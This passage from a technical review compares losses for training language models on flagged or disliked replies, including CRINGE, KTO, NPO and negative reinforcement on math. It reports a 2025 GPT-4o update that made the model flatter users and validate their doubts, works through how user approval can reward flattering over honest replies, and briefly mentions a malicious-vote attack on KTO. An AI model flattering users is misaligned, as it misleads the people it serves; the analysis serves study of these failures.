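The evidence from real conversations is weaker than these percentages suggest. The first measure is whether a revision does what the complaint requested, which favours a model that has read the complaint. The judge's verdicts also agreed only weakly with a human's (kappa was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers inserted errors into replies themselves, kappa was 0.81 and complaints still helped. These experiments tested revision rather than training, so they don't show that any training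 loss can use the same complaints to improve a model.

### When people dislike a good reply

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used a model to sort the real complaints, and it classified only 48% as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. In one case, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The complaint is reasonable, but the recipe may have been a good answer to the original request. A thumbs-down with no explanation would still count against the recipe, because it records only that one person was dissatisfied.

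This becomes more serious when most people are dissatisfied for the same bad reason. Suppose users ask a chatbot about business plans with an obvious flaw. An honest reply that opens with "Unfortunately" gets 40 thumbs-ups and 60 thumbs-downs, while a flattering one that opens with "Great" gets 90 and 10. Director's classifier scores for the two openings would settle at 0.4 and 0.9. With gamma at 1, these scores would cut the probability of the honest opening relative to the flattering one by more than half. With gamma at 5, they would cut it by a factor of about 58.

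Every user in this example reported their reaction truthfully, so none of them is a troll. Filtering could make things worse, because a classifier trained on these marks would learn that the honest reply is bad, and a user-level filter might then discard the users who approved of it.

OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy,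 because such feedback can favour agreeable replies.

The account doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs feedback, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI describes no test of a version without the new reward. OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, so the episode is not evidence about unlikelihood, CRINGE or Director in particular. It does show that public approval can fail as a check on training. OpenAI also uses thumbs feedback in the small trials it runs before a release, and the people who tried this update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

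An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) similarly uses heart reactions partly because they correlate with whether users stay with the chatbot. That may filter out passing moods, but people can also keep returning to a chatbot that flatters them.

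*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) covers a wider range of reactions from users of a public chatbot, including explicit feedback, emojis and requests for a new reply. For most of these signals, a separate classifier learns to predict whether a reply will trigger the signal. If users dislike a correct refusal, an accurate classifier will predict that dislike, and the developer still has to decide whether to train the model against the refusal. The paper describes how best to use such signals in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

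## Tests on larger instruction-following models

Most of the dialogue experiments used models with between 400 million and 3 billion parameters. Developers now usually start with a larger model and first train it to imitate thousands of good answers to instructions, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. A rejected reply from such a model is less likely to be an insult and more likely to be the weaker of two reasonable answers. Penalizing every word in such a reply may therefore do more harm than it did with the small chatbots. Of the three methods, CRINGE has been tested most directly in this setting. Two newer losses use the same kind of flag in other ways.

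### Pairwise CRINGE

Xu and colleagues, in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, adapted CRINGE to preferences, where people see two replies to the same instruction and pick the better one. The original version, which they call binary CRINGE, treats the preferred reply as good and the other as flagged. The pairwise version first measures how far the good reply is ahead,

$$M = \log P(\text{good reply}) - \log P(\text{bad reply})$$

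and then multiplies the whole loss by a gate between 0 and 1:

$$L = \sigma\!\left(\frac{b - M}{\tau}\right)\left(L_{\text{cross-entropy}}(\text{good}) + \alpha\,L_{\text{CRINGE}}(\text{bad})\right)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, b is the margin at which the gate is half open, and τ controls how gradually it closes. In the first round of training on human preferences, b was −10 and τ was 10.

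| Margin M | Good reply compared with bad reply | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | 10 trillion times less likely | 0.88 |
| −10 | 22,000 times less likely | 0.50 |
| 0 | equally likely | 0.27 |
| 10 | 22,000 times more likely | 0.12 |
| 30 | 10 trillion times more likely | 0.02 |

(If both replies have 100 tokens, a margin of 10 means that the average token of the good reply is only about 10% more likely.)

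The gate also scales the ordinary training on the good reply, so the model learns little from a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Training can also lower the loss by closing the gate, which raises the good reply's total probability relative to the bad one's. This part of the update works on whole replies, while the CRINGE part works on single tokens.

The formula sums the log-probabilities of a reply's tokens, but the published code averages them, so anyone who reuses the code should check this step. With averages, the margin M would practically never fall to −10. Xu and colleagues also tested a version with a hard cut-off, which trains only on pairs with a margin below b. With b set to −10, that version would have learned nothing from averages, yet it clearly improved on its starting model, so the experiments probably used sums.

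### Separating the loss from the extra round

The first test again targeted repetition, which can be counted exactly, and used GPT-2 Medium, a small model. For each of 49,285 passages, the preferred continuation was generated with a decoding rule that blocks repeats. The rejected one was generated without that rule and contained at least one repeated three-token sequence.

| Model | Repeated three-token sequences | F1 |
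|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 15.2 | 11.7 |
| Binary CRINGE, first round | 1.2 | 11.3 |
| Pairwise CRINGE, first round | 1.4 | 12.4 |
| Human text | 0.9 | – |

After a second round, pairwise CRINGE and DPO were both close to the human level of repetition, and binary CRINGE was slightly further from it. Pairwise CRINGE had the highest F1, a little above DPO's, while binary CRINGE's was still no higher than the starting model's. Both versions of CRINGE learned from the same pairs, so the pairwise version's gate seems to have prevented some loss of quality.

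The larger test used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for training methods that learn from preferences. The comparison included PPO, which uses reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on people's preferences, and DPO, which directly raises the preferred reply's probability relative to the rejected one's.

Xu and colleagues took a LLaMA-7B already trained on 10,000 model answers and trained it further on 10,000 human preferences. For the second round, the model wrote four replies to each of 20,000 new instructions, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst became a new pair. A language model then compared the final models' answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

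| Training | Win rate, first round | Win rate, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Binary CRINGE | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| Pairwise CRINGE, hard cut-off | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Pairwise CRINGE | 52.0% | 54.7% |

(The starting model won 36.7% and a PPO model from AlpacaFarm 48.5%.)

In the paper's main comparison, pairwise CRINGE after two rounds leads DPO after one round by 4.5 points. When DPO also gets a second round, the lead shrinks to 1.1 points. A win rate on 805 instructions has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Each result averages three training runs, but this doesn't remove the error because all three were tested on the same instructions. The advantage of pairwise CRINGE over DPO could therefore be due to chance. Its advantage over binary CRINGE is much larger, at 6 to 7 points, and appears in both rounds.

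Binary CRINGE still improved on the starting model by 9 points in the first round, so its benefits apparently extend to a model of this size. But the preferred replies may have supplied much of that gain, and again no model was trained on them alone for comparison. The labels also suited the binary version poorly, since a reply can lose a comparison without being bad. Real thumbs-downs could suit it better, although about half of the replies that BlenderBot 3's public users flagged were acceptable, according to crowdworkers. Xu and colleagues saw no sign that the model deteriorated, but on AlpacaFarm they report only win rates, which would miss most over-suppression.

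### KTO: learning from one reply at a time

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for replies that people have marked good or bad without comparing them. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and measures how much training has changed a reply's probability:

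$$r = \log\frac{P_{\text{model}}(\text{reply})}{P_{\text{reference}}(\text{reply})}$$

The losses are then

$$L_{\text{good}} = \lambda_{\text{good}}\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z))\right], \qquad L_{\text{bad}} = \lambda_{\text{bad}}\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(z - r))\right]$$

where the two λ are weights, β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and z estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting point. To calculate z, the program pairs each prompt in a small batch with a reply to a different prompt, averages r over these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with 0. If the model has merely become more likely to write a certain kind of text everywhere, z rises as well, so the good replies get little credit for it.

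For a bad reply, KTO multiplies the update from reversed training by a weight that is largest when r equals z. With β at 0.1, the weight is 79% of its maximum when r is 10 below z, and 3% when r is 50 below or above z. KTO therefore pushes less on flagged replies that have already become rare, as unlikelihood does, but it also pushes less on those that training has made much more likely.

Like unlikelihood, KTO treats every word of a flagged reply as flagged. But within a reply, KTO and reversed training push least against predictable words such as "are", while unlikelihood pushes hardest against them.

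The following scores come from a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral. The researchers trained it on preference pairs that they had split into good and bad replies. GSM8K contains school math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard a mix of reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, only one reply from each pair | 50.0 | 49.9 |
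| KTO, without z | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, push fades only for replies already learned | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, push never fades | 42.0 | 6.1 |

The last version uses ordinary training on the good replies and fully reversed training on the bad ones. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard collapsed, but it stayed above the starting model in mathematics, so it had not completely lost the ability to write. A less drastic change, halving the weight on good replies, also lowered KTO's BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 30.5, which makes smaller differences on that benchmark hard to trust.

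The version with one reply from each pair is closest to thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Ethayarajh and colleagues repeated this test with Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, another collection of ranked replies. KTO's answers beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time when it trained on one reply per prompt and 65.2% when it trained on all replies, while DPO's beat them 60.0% of the time. The one-reply version used 72% less data than the full version. The 90% margins of error are about 3.6 points, so the one-reply version may not be better than DPO.

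In another test, they threw away 90% of the good replies and multiplied the weight on the remaining ones by about 13. Llama-7B trained this way still did better than when trained with DPO on the full data. They generally advise giving the good replies a total weight of 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones, but suggest that more weight on bad replies may work better for preventing toxicity.

### Does model size matter?

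Ethayarajh and colleagues tested Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7 to 30 billion. Without prior supervised fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion. The two methods did not differ significantly on Pythia at any size. The researchers suggest that a model needs a minimum capacity before the choice of loss matters. But the largest Pythia has more parameters than the smallest Llama, so the quality of the starting model may matter more than its size.

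They also found that preference training added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. This seems to conflict with AlpacaFarm, where DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate by 13.5 points, possibly because the data differed. Their fine-tuning had already used some of the preferred replies from the preference data, whereas AlpacaFarm used separate answers. They note that the benefit would probably grow if the fine-tuning and preference data were less alike. A developer whose model already imitates the replies that users liked may therefore gain less from these losses than the AlpacaFarm results suggest.

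### KTO and wrong flags

KTO's push fades for replies that training has moved strongly in the other direction, so Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that it in effect ignores some mislabelled data. Suppose people flagged a correct answer by mistake, and training on similar answers has made it much more likely. Its r is then far above z, so the mistaken flag has little effect. The table gives some support for this argument, since removing that part of the fading lowered the score by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard.

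The protection is weak at the start of training, when every reply has an r of 0 and correct and mistaken flags have equal effect. It also weakens the effect of flags that are correct but hard to learn, as the paper acknowledges, and it cannot help when most of the flags on a subject are wrong. Hillel's attack with malicious votes worked against KTO, and Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they used KTO on complaints from real conversations.

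Training can also make good replies less likely along with the bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that this happens if the learning rate is too high. A developer can monitor it by tracking r for a set of good replies.

### Negative Preference Optimization

Zhang and colleagues faced a harder version of the problem in *Negative Preference Optimization* (NPO), because machine unlearning supplies text to remove and nothing to put in its place. Reversed training had made their model's usefulness collapse. They took the DPO loss and dropped the preferred reply, which leaves

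$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{P_{\text{model}}}{P_{\text{reference}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is how the KTO version whose push fades only for replies already learned treats bad replies, with z set to 0. The update is again that of reversed training, multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2\,P_{\text{model}}^{\beta}}{P_{\text{model}}^{\beta} + P_{\text{reference}}^{\beta}}$$

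At the start the two probabilities are equal and W is 1, so NPO begins exactly like reversed training. With β at 0.1, W falls to 0.54 once the text's log-probability has dropped by 10 (making the text 22,000 times less likely), and to 0.01 once it has dropped by 50. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple classification problem, reversed training moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves it only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

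NPO's reference model slows the damage but doesn't reduce the first push, so unlikelihood is gentler on flagged replies that the model would hardly ever write. If "stupid" already has a probability of only 0.01, NPO first pushes its logit down by 0.99, compared with 0.01 for unlikelihood. NPO's push depends on how far the word's probability has fallen since training began, while unlikelihood's depends on its current probability.

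Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on Llama-2-7B-chat, which had learned question-and-answer biographies of 200 invented authors. They used a statistical test to compare the model after unlearning with one that had never seen the biographies to be forgotten, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as success. When the model had to forget two authors, reversed training came closest after six steps and then got much worse. When it had to forget 20, DPO and KTO failed, and only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining biographies succeeded while keeping the model useful.

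The ordinary training protected the model, and raising its weight from 0 to 2 also made the model better at forgetting. At a weight of 5, forgetting became worse again. Zhang and colleagues suspect that ordinary training preserves sentence patterns, so that the penalty can act mainly on the facts. This fits the dialogue experiments, in which training on good text was needed to restore the probability of harmless words.

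However, a model can do well on an unlearning test and still give bad replies. After NPO, the model answered questions about forgotten authors with fluent sentences containing false details, which counts as success on the test. Someone who flags a wrong answer wants the right one, but NPO provides no information about what that is. In the same experiments, DPO tended to make the model reply "I don't know" to ordinary questions, a clear case of over-suppression.

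### Training only on wrong answers

In mathematics, penalizing wrong answers without supplying replacements has worked much better. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer 7,500 problems eight times each, then trained it only to avoid the wrong answers, only to repeat the right ones, or to do both. They then measured the share of new problems for which at least one of k attempts was correct. The new problems included competition problems from MATH and harder ones from AIME 2025.

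| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training on right answers made single attempts more accurate but narrowed the range of solutions. Given 256 attempts, the model solved fewer MATH problems than before this training. Training on wrong answers improved single attempts nearly as much without this loss. The AIME figures are less informative because the competition has only 30 problems, so a difference of 3.3 points is a single problem.

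The penalty seems mainly to have brought out abilities the model already had. Another model, Qwen3-4B, solves 94.5% of MATH problems on the first attempt in its "thinking" mode. Penalizing wrong answers raised its ordinary mode to 94.0%, while training on right answers did not improve it.

The model didn't collapse partly because it kept generating new answers during training. Rare tokens seldom appeared in those answers, so training seldom lowered their probability further. Training also stopped lowering a token's probability once it had fallen about 20% from its value when the model generated the answer.

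Even so, performance declined noticeably after several hundred training steps on wrong answers alone. Including the right answers at a tenth of the weight prevented the decline, so long training runs with a penalty probably still need some good examples.

These results are weaker evidence about training on human flags than about training on mathematics. A program compared every answer with a known solution, so the labels were almost always right, and the model could already solve most of the problems. People's flags are often wrong or a matter of taste, and Zhu and colleagues leave open whether the method works for subjective tasks. *EAPO* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B on open-ended questions, which are slightly closer to ordinary conversation. Wrong-answer training again kept the output more varied and raised the reward faster than right-answer training did. It also produced longer replies, which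 the paper interprets as room for longer reasoning, though in a chatbot they might just be more tiring to read.

### Why a penalty can narrow or widen the output

The finding that penalties preserve variety appears to contradict the squeezing effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes this effect as training that takes probability away from every reply except the one the model is most confident about. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) uses it to explain why running DPO for too long on a fixed set of pairs makes even the preferred replies less likely.

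The two results are compatible because the effect of a penalty depends on how likely the penalized word is. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, so a higher value means more varied output. The table shows the effect of one step of reversed training, with a learning rate of 1, on the word "stupid" after "You are so".

| Probability of "stupid" | Most likely other word | Entropy before | Entropy after |
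|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | "right", 0.30 | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| 0.01 | "right", 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Penalizing the model's most likely word evens out the probabilities, but penalizing a word that is already unlikely makes the most likely word even more likely. A model trained on its own fresh mistakes is mostly penalized for likely words, while a fixed set of bad replies contains more and more unlikely words as training proceeds. Ren and Sutherland's framework also explains why running DPO on newly written replies helps.

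Other work supports this explanation. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read both images and text, finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected reply is an "easy negative", one the model already rates as poor. It attributes squeezing to the unregulated push on such replies, not to preference training as a whole. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, because models learn more from these than from random mistakes, as Hamdan and Yuret had found. Recent flags on a chatbot's current replies should therefore be safer and more useful than a large archive of flags on an older version.

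More entropy is not always better. Overly even predictions probably caused the nonsense words in Jiang and colleagues' tests of unlikelihood, and the decline that Zhu and colleagues saw after hundreds of steps might have a similar cause. Zhu and colleagues counted correct answers and did not measure how well the model wrote, so their results are weak evidence about fluency.

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object to using the squeezing effect to explain a whole training run. The effect describes one negative update, but DPO and PPO combine negative updates with positive ones, and the model changes between steps. The team took replies from the fully trained model and calculated, for earlier versions of it, whether the negative part of the update alone would make those replies more or less likely.

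With NPO, which has no positive part, the negative updates steadily moved two small Llama models towards their final replies. With DPO on Pythia-2.8B, the positive part accounted for most of this movement on prompts like those in the training data. On prompts from a different dataset, the negative part at first moved the model away from its final replies and later towards them. In PPO and GRPO, the negative part mostly counteracted the positive part, and this would keep the model producing alternative replies.

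This agrees with Zhu and colleagues that penalties help maintain variety during reinforcement learning, but it contradicts the idea that penalties always steer the model towards a preferred replacement. The method shows which updates led to the final replies, but not whether those replies were good. Wang and colleagues report better results when they changed the strength of the negative part during training. Researchers still disagree about why reinforcement learning reduces variety. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists Ren and Sutherland's account as one of several and adds its own, in which random variation builds up over a long run and degrades the distribution the model is learning.

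### Use of the three methods since 2023

Researchers have continued to use unlikelihood mainly to penalize selected words, as in the 2024 experiments on translation errors and insecure code. They used the original CRINGE as a baseline for Click and for the pairwise version of CRINGE. The recent system most similar to Director may be Kuaishou's recommendation system, which is not a chatbot.

Much of the recent research on learning from bad examples uses other losses. Wang and colleagues credit Welleck and colleagues with the general idea of negative learning, but their own experiments cover NPO, DPO, PPO and GRPO. When replies are labelled individually as good or bad, KTO is a natural alternative to unlikelihood, CRINGE and Director, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual. The losses in research papers are a poor guide to what companies use on their own flagged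 replies, so it remains unclear how widely developers use the three methods in 2026. KTO's tests did not include any of the three. Comparing KTO with them directly on real thumbs-downs would be more informative than their separate results.
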